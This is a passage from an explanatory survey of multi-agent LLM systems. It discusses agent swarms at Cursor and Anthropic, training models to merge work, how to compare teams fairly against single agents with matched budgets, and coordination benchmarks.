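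Cursor also replaced Git with its own version control system, which has handled peaks of about 1,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, per second. When changes conflicted, workers either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own, so a neutral agent now resolves conflicts. An earlier swarm had also used an agent to integrate changes, but it created more bottlenecks than it removed, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Large files that many agents tried to edit also caused problems. When a worker reports such a file, the system blocks further changes to it until another agent has split it up. Agents also hesitated to change core code. The newer swarm lets them do so if they leave a comment explaining why, which other agents find when their own code stops compiling.

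The two swarms behaved very differently with Grok 4.5 in both roles:

| | Older swarm | Newer swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Textual conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor stopped the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most disputed file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

The newer swarm avoided most conflicts by making far fewer commits. The older swarm had about one conflict per commit. If the newer swarm kept up its early pace for four hours, it had up to one conflict for every two commits.

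After four hours, the newer swarm scored between 73% and 85% with four combinations of models, while the older one scored between 11% and 77%. The newer swarm later reached 100% with all four. It also wrote much less code. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker, both versions eventually passed every test, but the older swarm needed 64,305 lines and the newer one 9,908.

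Costs depended mainly on the workers, which used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. Using GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, of which $9,373 was for the workers. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as planner with Composer workers cost $1,339, of which $411 was for the workers. This result favors Cursor's own product. The newer swarm also changed many things at once, so the experiment does not show which changes mattered most.

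It is also not a controlled comparison with a single agent. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which cost $5,153 and $20,057 respectively according to The Decoder, but graded those runs only informally. Lin does not make clear whether "on their own" means one agent or a swarm that used the same model throughout.

### Anthropic builds a C compiler

Anthropic's team was smaller and had no main agent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates code in the C language into processor instructions. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the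 others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Getting the kernel to compile and run was a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work.

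Carlini used GCC, an existing compiler known to work, to split the problem. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, at least one file in that selection had exposed a bug, and the agent could narrow it down by switching some of the files back to GCC. For example, if one file out of 64 is responsible, halving the selection each time finds it in six tests. Agents with different selections could then fix different bugs at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, like the two price functions, and finding them took further tests. The method depended on a finished compiler to compare with, which a team building something new would not have.

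Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests for every change, but the problem never went away entirely. The project took two weeks and almost $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor, although it still relied on GCC for one step on one of them. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* reports a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared it to a competent textbook implementation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to Claude and to agent teams. Carlini also did not give a single agent the same task and budget, so the project shows that a team of agents can build a large program, but not that it does so better than one agent.

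### Has merging itself been trained?

Methods such as LEAD-RL only indirectly train the main agent to merge its subagents' work, because the agent's reward for the final answer also depends on how well it divided the task and instructed the subagents.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to merge solutions as a separate task. They gave it eight finished solutions to a problem, had it write several merged answers, and rewarded each answer with 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. All the answers in a GRPO group came from the same eight solutions, so differences in reward reflected only the merging. The choice of training examples also affected accuracy. Training only on hard sets of solutions, where the majority answer was wrong, left average accuracy at 41.7%, almost the same as without training. Using all the examples gave 43.0%, and combining all the hard sets with half as many easy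 ones gave the best result, 46.5%.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses the same reward but trains one model both to write solutions and to merge them. The model learns to merge solutions written by its current version, so its merging adapts to the mistakes it makes as training proceeds.

In *Merge-Bench*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to resolve textual merge conflicts in Java code. Apart from points for correct formatting, the reward was 1 for matching the developer's resolution exactly, 0.5 for matching it except in comments and spacing, 0.1 for leaving the conflict in place, and 0 for anything else. The 0.1 is meant to discourage bad guesses, but it does so only weakly, because a guess with a 20% chance of an exact match gets an average reward of 0.2, twice as much as leaving the conflict in place. The trained model matched the developer's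 code, ignoring comments and spacing, in 59% of conflicts.

A model cannot learn from this reward to handle conflicts of meaning that Git misses, because every training example starts from a textual conflict. The reward also gives no credit for a correct resolution that differs from the developer's. Running the tests for both changes on the combined code would address both problems, if the tests cover how the changes interact and the agents cannot edit the tests. Mediratta and colleagues propose using their tasks this way to train agents to agree on interfaces and ownership before writing code, but have not yet tried it.

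## What is a fair comparison between a team and a single agent?

Five agents that debate a question over two rounds make ten calls to the model, while a single agent that answers once makes one. If the team scores higher, the improvement may come from the agents' messages or from the nine extra calls. Voting over ten independent answers often beats a single answer, even with no communication between agents.

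Best-of-N, which counts a success if any attempt is right, is a suitable baseline for a team when a test can identify a correct attempt. Otherwise the independent attempts have to be combined into one answer, usually by majority vote, since the team also gives only one.

### Separating debate from extra attempts

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the two effects separately. Five copies of a model answered each question independently. In the debate, every agent then read all five answers and revised its own, twice, before a final vote. For comparison, Choi and colleagues also took a vote on the first answers, before any agent had read another's. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and seven tests that ranged from arithmetic to medical exam questions. These are the averages over the 14 combinations:

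| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Vote on five independent answers | 74.7% |
| Vote after the debate | 71.5% |

Voting alone adds about 7.6 points over a single answer, and the debate then loses about 3.1 of them, leaving a gain of 4.5 points. The vote used five calls and the debate used 15, so a vote with 15 calls might have beaten the debate by more. Longer debates did worse, with accuracy falling to 69.1% after five rounds of revision. In another version, a central agent merged the answers in each of two rounds, and accuracy was 63.2%, lower than for a single answer.

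More than two thirds of the average gap between the debate and the vote comes from the arithmetic test, where one model scored 99% with a vote and 76% after debating. Without that test, the debate scores about 1.2 points lower than the vote. The debate also beat the vote in 6 of the 14 combinations, so the experiment is better evidence that debate adds little than that it does harm.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of belief. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's weight each time it reads that answer. If all five agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, each gives the right answer 60% of the time. Of the five answers an agent then reads, including its own, three are right on average. Its weights become 6 and 4 on average, so its expected chance of giving the right answer is still 60%. In this model,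 debate changes what individual agents believe but does not make them more accurate on average. The model ignores the content of the arguments, so it does not cover an agent that recognizes one sound proof among four wrong answers.

### Six resources and four kinds of baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi developed Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE) as a general method for such comparisons. Experimenters record six resources for both systems: thinking tokens, total tokens (those the model reads and writes), money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools.

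Two systems rarely match on all six resources. For example, a debate and a vote that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. Before they see the results, experimenters declare which resources they will match, so that they can't pick whichever one makes their team look best. They treat the use of an unmeasured resource as unknown rather than zero.

PACE sorts single-agent baselines into four classes:

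| Class | Baseline | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A | One answer, with the model always choosing its most probable next token | Whether extra attempts explain the team's gain |
| B | A vote on several independent answers, with no check that resources are equal | Whether one side used more tokens, money or time |
| C | A single agent with the same limit on a stated resource | Whether the result holds for other resources and budgets |
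| D | A single agent tested at many budgets | Whether the result holds for other resources |

Class D is useful because the size of the budget can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites an experiment in which Tran and Kiela gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens. With 100 tokens, the multi-agent systems led by 7.7 points. With 500, they trailed by 1.2 points, and with 1,000 or more, they trailed by 2.3 to 3.5. The 100-token budget cut off both systems' reasoning, so testing only at that budget would have been misleading.

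### When a gain counts

PACE credits a team with a gain only if it outperforms a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. If a baseline did equally well or better with no more resources, PACE rules out a gain. It treats any other result as undetermined.

Suppose that total tokens are the declared resource, and that a team scores 75% with as many tokens as 20 independent samples:

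| Baseline | Baseline's score | Verdict on the team's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on 5 samples | 72% | Undetermined, because the baseline used fewer tokens |
| Vote on 5 samples | 76% | Ruled out |
| Vote on 20 samples | 72% | Credited |
| Vote on 30 samples | 76% | Undetermined, because the baseline used more tokens |

A gain credited to the team is a gain only over the baseline tested. A single agent might have done better by using the same tokens for one long chain of reasoning instead of 20 short ones.

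### How many samples equal one debate?

A debate costs more than its number of calls suggests, because the agents also read one another's messages. Let K be the number of agents and T the number of rounds, including the first answers. One independent sample consists of a prompt of c tokens and an answer of ℓ tokens. The debate makes KT calls, each with a prompt and an answer. From the second round on, each agent also reads K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens, so the total is

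KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

Dividing by c + ℓ, the cost of one sample, gives the number of samples that use as many tokens as the debate:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r = ℓ/(c + ℓ), the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the result is 10 + 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. The ten-call debate therefore has to beat a vote on 20 samples. The number rises quickly with the size of the team:

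| Agents | Samples for two rounds | Samples for three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 35 |
| 10 | 65 | 120 |
| 20 | 230 | 440 |

These figures assume that r = 0.5 and that each agent reads only the previous round's messages. If every agent rereads all messages from earlier rounds, including its own, a three-round debate among five agents uses the same budget as 52.5 samples instead of 35.

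Matching the team and the single agent on cost can give a different result from matching them on tokens, because providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. Suppose that prompts and answers are 500 tokens each and that reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. In the debate with five agents and two rounds, the agents together read 15,000 tokens and write 5,000, which costs as much as writing 8,000. One sample from a single agent costs as much as writing 600 tokens, so about 13 samples match the debate's cost, while 20 match its token count.

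The formula applies to debates in which every agent reads every other agent's messages. Subagents that report only to a main agent read far less, but their number and the length of their work vary by task, so experimenters have to add up these teams' tokens from the logs.

### What happens to published gains

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied PACE to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. Five compared the same teams with both a single answer and a vote, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. Teams beat the single answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of these they did no better than the vote. Most of those 53 gains over the single answer were weak, and only about 15 were larger than chance would normally produce.

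Across 474 comparisons with votes or resource-matched agents, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to come out ahead in 74%. PACE's rule gives these verdicts on all 516 configurations:

| Verdict | Configurations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gain ruled out | 356 | 69% |
| Gain credited | 51 | 10% |
| Undetermined | 109 | 21% |

Weak baselines are only part of the explanation, because teams also scored 3.2 points lower on average than a single answer. Some teams may not have worked properly. One framework using an 8-billion-parameter model scored 5% to 25% on six tests, while the same model alone scored 40% to 86%.

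One of the nine studies found a small advantage for teams. On 1,000 exam questions, debate scored 70.0% and a system that merges several answers scored 71.4%, compared with 68.7% for a vote on ten samples. The study compared these scores at roughly equal computation but did not match computation question by question.

The nine studies are not a representative sample. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a systematic search, then added four of seven further candidates. Six of the nine are skeptical audits of multi-agent systems, and one paper supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. In a sensitivity check, adding two hypothetical studies with positive results made the average deficit statistically uncertain.

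The studies also mostly use short questions that fit in one context window. Only 62 of the 474 comparisons involve software engineering or web browsing, and 18 of those use 20 problems each. The audit therefore provides little evidence about long tasks in which each subagent fills its own context window, where using a main agent with subagents should help most.

### Shared and divided evidence

When every agent has the same evidence, messages cannot add information about the answer, but they can help a model use the evidence better, as extra computation does. When agents hold different evidence, messages can supply facts that independent sampling would not, however many samples are drawn. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested both situations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

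The test for shared evidence used 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Five agents answered each question and then revised their answers in two more rounds. In a placebo version, the messages the agents read came from other questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote on 16 answers | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
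| Debate with messages from other questions | 55.0% | 19,144 |

The debate scored 15.9 points higher than a single answer but slightly lower than the vote, which used fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference (debate minus vote) runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so debate could still have a small advantage. Irrelevant messages produced nearly the same accuracy as real ones, which suggests that most of the debate's gain came from repeated attempts.

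In the divided-evidence task, the agents had to choose the best of four candidates on ten criteria. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favored a wrong candidate. The other six criteria favored the right one, but each agent saw only two of them, so every agent's own evidence favored the wrong candidate.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
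| Vote on 5 answers from partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote on 30 answers from partial evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | |

Adding more votes made the result worse because they repeated the same mistake. The debate beat the larger vote by 17 points with almost the same number of tokens, but it still did worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all of their private evidence on only 6% of the problems. When all five agents had chosen the wrong candidate, an agent changed its choice 4% of the time after reading its teammates' messages and 63% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. A team can therefore beat a fair baseline without pooling its evidence. Showing how badly the debate had gone also required the placebo messages and the agent that had all the evidence.

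Other models have similar trouble with divided evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites HiddenBench, a test of 15 models in which groups scored 30.1% when the information was divided among their members, while single agents with all of it scored 80.7%.

### Matching information and training

A team can also win because it has better tools or has seen more documents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a proof by Ao and colleagues that if two systems differ in both their organization and their information, a difference in their scores cannot show which of the two mattered. In a likely example from PACE's audit, a team designed by experts scored 96.5% on one benchmark, compared with 57.0% for a vote, but only the team had specialized tools and checks for the task.

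*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* tried to avoid this problem by comparing five ways of organizing agents while keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same. The agents forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets without web search. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Total computation still varied between designs, so the experiment controlled it less tightly than the information available to the agents.

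The single agent should also get training that matches the team's, as in Jha and colleagues' maze experiment. If developers train a team on a kind of task and compare it with an untrained agent, the team may win because of its training. PACE has a similar rule for designing teams. If developers use tokens to search for the best arrangement of agents, the single agent should get the same number of tokens for improving its prompts or sampling.

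### Equal tokens or equal time?

Giving a team and a single agent the same number of tokens can be unfair to a team whose purpose is speed. If 20 subagents work in parallel for 10 minutes each, a single agent that uses the same number of tokens at the same pace needs 200 minutes. An engineer who has to find the cause of an outage within 15 minutes can't use that agent's answer, however accurate it is. In this case, the relevant comparison is what each system can deliver in 15 minutes.

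Giving the team and the single agent equal time is fairer when there is a deadline and delay matters more than the expense of computation. Giving them equal tokens or equal money makes more sense when the work can run overnight or when many users share a limited number of machines. If only time is matched, a team can win just by using more machines, so the comparison should still report tokens and money.

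Independent agents can run in parallel too. While a debate runs for three one-minute rounds, each independent agent could think for three minutes before the vote. An equal-time test should therefore compare the team with both a parallel vote and one agent working in sequence. None of the nine studies in PACE's audit controlled for elapsed time, so they cannot show whether teams reach a given accuracy sooner.

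Experimenters need to time both systems directly, since critical steps only approximate waiting time and redundant subagents inflate the idealized speedup.

### Testing whether the messages helped

Meiklejohn (2026) points out in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* that ordinary benchmarks do not measure communication overhead, redundant work or recovery after an agent fails. An experimenter can learn more about coordination by changing one part of the team and running it again.

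Turning messages off is the simplest such test, but it can exaggerate their value if the team learned to depend on them, as in Jha and colleagues' maze search. A better test also includes a team trained without messages from the start.

Turning messages off also gives each agent less to read and may remove whole rounds of revision. Replacing the messages with text from other problems keeps the rounds and roughly the same amount of reading, so it tests whether the content mattered. However, irrelevant text can distract or mislead an agent. Messages can also be shuffled among the agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried both on 15 school mathematics problems, and accuracy was 80% whether the messages were real, shuffled or irrelevant. With so few problems, the test could have missed even a fairly large effect.

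If the agents answer independently before they communicate, an experimenter can check whether communication helped without any new runs, by comparing a vote on those first answers with the final result. On the MMLU-Pro questions, stopping after the vote would have used 78% fewer tokens than the full debate and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 3.4.

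It is hard to tell from a transcript alone whether an agent used a message. Models often change their answer when they retry a question, so a new answer after a message does not prove that the message caused the change. Evaluators have to compare the transcript with a run in which the agents retried without messages.

Experimenters can test larger teams to see whether coordination holds up as agents are added. But if each added agent brings its own token budget, the larger team also has more computation. To separate these effects, experimenters can test each team size twice, once with a fixed token budget per agent and once with a fixed total, and compare each result with that of a vote given the same total budget.

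An evaluation should count duplicated work separately, because it may not affect the answer. The right unit depends on the task, and could be rooms searched, documents read or code written by more than one agent. Lin, for example, counted three SQL packages in Cursor's older swarm. The count should leave out deliberate repetition, such as a second agent checking an important calculation.

### Differences that come from chance

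The same team can score differently from one run to the next. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites an experiment by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy with Claude Haiku 4.5 on simulated customer-service tasks. Two equivalent configurations differed by 10 points in one run of 100 tasks and not at all in another, so a gain of 5 or 10 points from a single run of this kind could be noise.

Both systems should attempt the same problems, and experimenters should repeat the training as well as the test, since luck affects both.

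Choosing the best of many designs makes chance differences look like progress. In a PACE simulation where teams were no better than the baseline, choosing the best of 20 designs and judging it on the same problems produced a false gain 24.6% of the time. Testing the winner on new problems reduced this to 2.0%.

### Benchmarks for coordination

Some benchmarks isolate coordination by dividing the information among the agents. *SILO-BENCH*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, uses 30 such algorithmic tasks and assigns no roles, so the agents have to organize themselves. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the agents exchange information but fail to combine it into correct answers.

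*When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* introduces MAS-BENCH, in which each agent holds part of a list and the team has to sort the whole list. The agents can message everyone, message one another directly or use a shared store. Success falls sharply as the team grows, because agents lose track of the shared state, follow different conventions or fail to agree on when they have finished. Since sorting is easy for a single agent with the whole list, these failures reflect problems with coordination more than with reasoning.

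Three unrelated benchmarks share the name SwarmBench. The oldest, from *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), places agents on a grid where each sees only the squares around it and communicates only locally. Its five tasks include surrounding a target, gathering food and moving an object together. Models available at the time coordinated to some extent, but results varied widely from task to task.

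The second, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tests main agents on 400 problems in eight kinds of task, such as downloading files, finding the cause of a system failure and writing a long survey. The main agent cannot use tools or answer by itself, and it sees only part of the material. Every main agent chooses its subagents from the same fixed set of models. The benchmark measures accuracy, cost and the time saved by parallel work. A judge model also scores how well the main agent divides the task, assigns the parts and merges the results. Merging received the lowest scores overall.

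GPT-5.4 was the best main agent, with an average accuracy of 50.5%. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained with PARL, ran the most subagents at once but averaged 32.8%, behind three other open-weight models. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of subagents. Kimi's result shows that a tendency to run many subagents can carry over to a new setting without a matching gain in accuracy or speed. It does not show that PARL failed, because Kimi was run outside the harness it was trained in.

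The benchmark compares main agents with one another and does not provide a fair test of teams against single agents. Gao and colleagues report single-agent scores only for the models that serve as subagents, so GPT-5.4, for instance, has none. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 33.1% as a main agent and 23.8% alone, but as a main agent it could call on other models and use more computation. Even so, it did slightly better alone on two of the eight tasks. Because the main agent must delegate, the benchmark also cannot test whether it knows when not to divide a task.

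Acyclic Labs, a startup, launched the third SwarmBench in November 2026 for teams of up to thousands of agents. According to TrustList's *SwarmBench by Acyclic Labs* (2026), it measures how well a model delegates and how well it speculates (anticipates later work and starts agents on it early). Speculation can save time if the guess is right but wastes computation if it is wrong, so a test has to count both time and computation. Acyclic found that some swarms did worse than a single agent and that the effect of adding agents depended on the type of work. TrustList gives no scores. Acyclic also sells into the area its benchmark measures, since it builds training environments for coordination, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

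## On which tasks does a team beat a single agent?

Teams have the clearest advantage on tasks whose parts can be done in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing agents on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, organization and benchmark. Older citations give 180, which counts only four of the benchmarks.

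One of the five arrangements is a single agent. In the independent team, three agents work separately, and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralized team, a main agent directs three subagents and checks their work. In the decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid team has a main agent, but its subagents can also message one another.

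| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a financial analyst's questions) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
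| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% on Finance Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and −70.0% on PlanCraft is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change over all benchmarks and designs was −0.3%.

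On Finance Agent, one subagent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. PlanCraft tasks don't divide into parts like these. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory.

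The independent team's poor results are not evidence against best-of-N or voting, because this team used neither.

### Does a good single agent leave nothing to gain?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts a score from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It implies that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts above that. This is plausible, because a better single agent leaves fewer failures to correct, while coordination still requires as much work.

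The benchmark averages fit the rule only loosely. Teams did worse than the single agent on SWE-bench Verified and PlanCraft, where the single agent scored above 45%, but the decentralized team did better on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 63%. Below the threshold, the single agent scored almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the teams' results were very different. Whether a team helps therefore seems to depend more on how well the task divides than on how hard it is.

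The statistical support is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. Results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations provide much less evidence than 260 independent observations. They call the falling returns their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single agent's score remains significant in a test that accounts for this similarity (p = 0.004). But that coefficient is positive, and it shows mainly that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. The falling returns come from a different coefficient, for the interaction between single-agent score and number of agents, and its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 in the same test. The results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench provide somewhat better support, since the threshold matched them for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

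The full formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. A simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add almost no predictive power. Kim and colleagues report that the formula picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But when they tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula wrongly predicted for each one that the hybrid team would be best.

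It is also unclear whether the teams and the single agent had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues state that they matched reasoning tokens, with an average of 4,800 per attempt. If three agents share that, each has 1,600, which leaves little room for both work and discussion. Yet the paper also reports that the teams had 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. The single agent and the centralized team succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The match may have covered reasoning but not the text that agents read from one another. If so, the teams' losses are more striking, and extra computation may partly explain their gain on Finance Agent.

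### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while a main agent that checks the work limits this to 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time and either multiple of that would exceed 100%.

The paper defines two kinds of amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Based on the average success rates, it is 63.0/53.4 = 1.18 for independent teams and 53.7/53.4 = 1.01 for centralized ones. The larger figures are for trace-level amplification, where traces are the logs of what the agents did. Kim and colleagues describe this as the extra work caused by coordination failures and estimate it by analyzing the logs' tokens.

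In the regression, trace-level amplification does not significantly predict performance on its own (p = 0.658), though one of its interactions, with the single agent's score, does (p = 0.022). The test is weak because each arrangement has the same amplification value on all six benchmarks, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the five arrangements. A main agent that checks results may well prevent errors, and the centralized team contradicted itself less often than the single agent did. But the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 do not measure how much a check improves the final result.

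### Can messages add information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team with the same budget. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then states that

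I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

I(Y; M) is the mutual information between the answer Y and the messages M, which measures how much reading the messages reduces uncertainty about the answer. Processing C into messages can lose information about Y but cannot add any. The best possible reader of C therefore makes no more errors than the best possible reader of M, because it could always write M itself and answer from that.

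The theorem applies to ideal readers, which make perfect use of their information, and language models do not. A model's own reasoning is also text produced from its context, so by the same inequality it adds no information about the answer. Reasoning still raises accuracy because it makes the information easier to use, and a message from another agent could help in the same way. The inequality also assumes that the single agent has all the information the team has. It is therefore a reason to doubt teams that discuss a short question, but not teams whose members read different documents.

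Tran and Kiela tested the argument with four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. They limited thinking tokens, those a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The sequential team splits the question into steps and passes a message from each step to the next. These are averages over the eight combinations of model and question set:

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
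|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent generally led except at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, though debate nearly caught up at larger budgets. The comparison tends to favor the team, because the budget is an upper limit and the single agent often used less of it. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 300 thinking tokens per question alone and about 500 as a sequential team. The single agent did lose in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, for example, it scored 41.9% on the harder set and debate scored 47.0%. Asking the single agent to analyze the question at greater length raised its score to 45.5%.

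The transcripts show that, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team had usually considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent when only the team was right. When only the single agent was right, the team had often drifted away from the question. In 23 of these 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

### Two ways for a team to catch up

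Tran and Kiela's first condition is that the single agent uses its context poorly. They created this situation by damaging the text that both systems received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly ahead. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not, although the single agent's lead shrank. Working in steps may therefore help a model recover from misleading text more than from missing text. Few real documents have 70% of their words replaced at random, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not how often it happens in practice.

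The second condition is extra computation. In *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026), a main agent directs workers to propose, compare and verify solutions. This raised accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by 4.7 to 18.0 points over a single direct call to the model. Users with enough computation benefit whatever the cause of the gain, but only a baseline given the same amount of computation, as in PACE, could show that a team was the best way to use it.

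### Information and work that one agent cannot hold

The argument against teams does not hold when no single agent can have all the information. Suppose that two hospitals may not share patient records, but each can run an agent on its own records and send general findings to the other. Neither agent could work out the other's findings by thinking longer. The number task that Jha and colleagues used to train s³ has the same structure. A team can then do what no member could do alone, but only if its members share the relevant information, which prompted teams often fail to do. If the records can legally and practically be put in one context, giving them to one agent is usually safer.

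A task can also be too large for one context. Two hundred reports of 10,000 tokens each contain 2 million tokens, twice the context window of a model such as Kimi K3. A single agent would have to read them in batches, take notes and clear its history. Its notes can lose information just as a subagent's report can, so it has no advantage over a team in what it can remember. It also has to read the batches one after another, while a team can read them in parallel.

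Wide searches combine large amounts of material with parts that rarely depend on one another. Kimi K2.5's swarm improved on a single agent's WideSearch score by about six points, though without a matched token budget. More recent results for web research come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. R&D World (2026) lists these scores on BrowseComp:

| Model | Single agent | Multi-agent | Difference |
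|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | +4.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | +5.3 |

For Mythos 5, the multi-agent version cut the share of wrong answers from 12.0% to 6.7%. Both models did better with multiple agents although their single-agent scores were far above 45%, so Kim and colleagues' threshold does not hold for every model and harness. But R&D World's table gives no token counts, so it is unclear whether the gains would remain if the single-agent and multi-agent versions had the same token budget.

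### Sharing discoveries during a search

The strongest evidence that communication itself can help comes from long searches in which agents can measure their progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical copies of a model a shared directory and no assigned roles. Each agent chose a different approach, then posted results and failures with evidence that others could check. The researchers instructed agents to adopt a teammate's approach only if it was clearly better, and to keep some variation of their own.

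The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar games without instructions. Each has 6 to 10 levels, and what an agent learns on one level helps with the next. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models solve the games too easily to leave room for improvement. They compared each team with the best of the same number of independent agents:

| Number of agents | Independent agents, best result | Team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
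|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% of games solved | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The teams of five solved only four of the 25 games in at least one trial, but the differences between teams and single agents on those four were large. In LP85, none of the 64 single agents reached the end, while 65% of the teams of five did. Repeated sampling is unlikely to close that gap, because an agent that never gets past a middle level leaves nothing for the next agent to build on.

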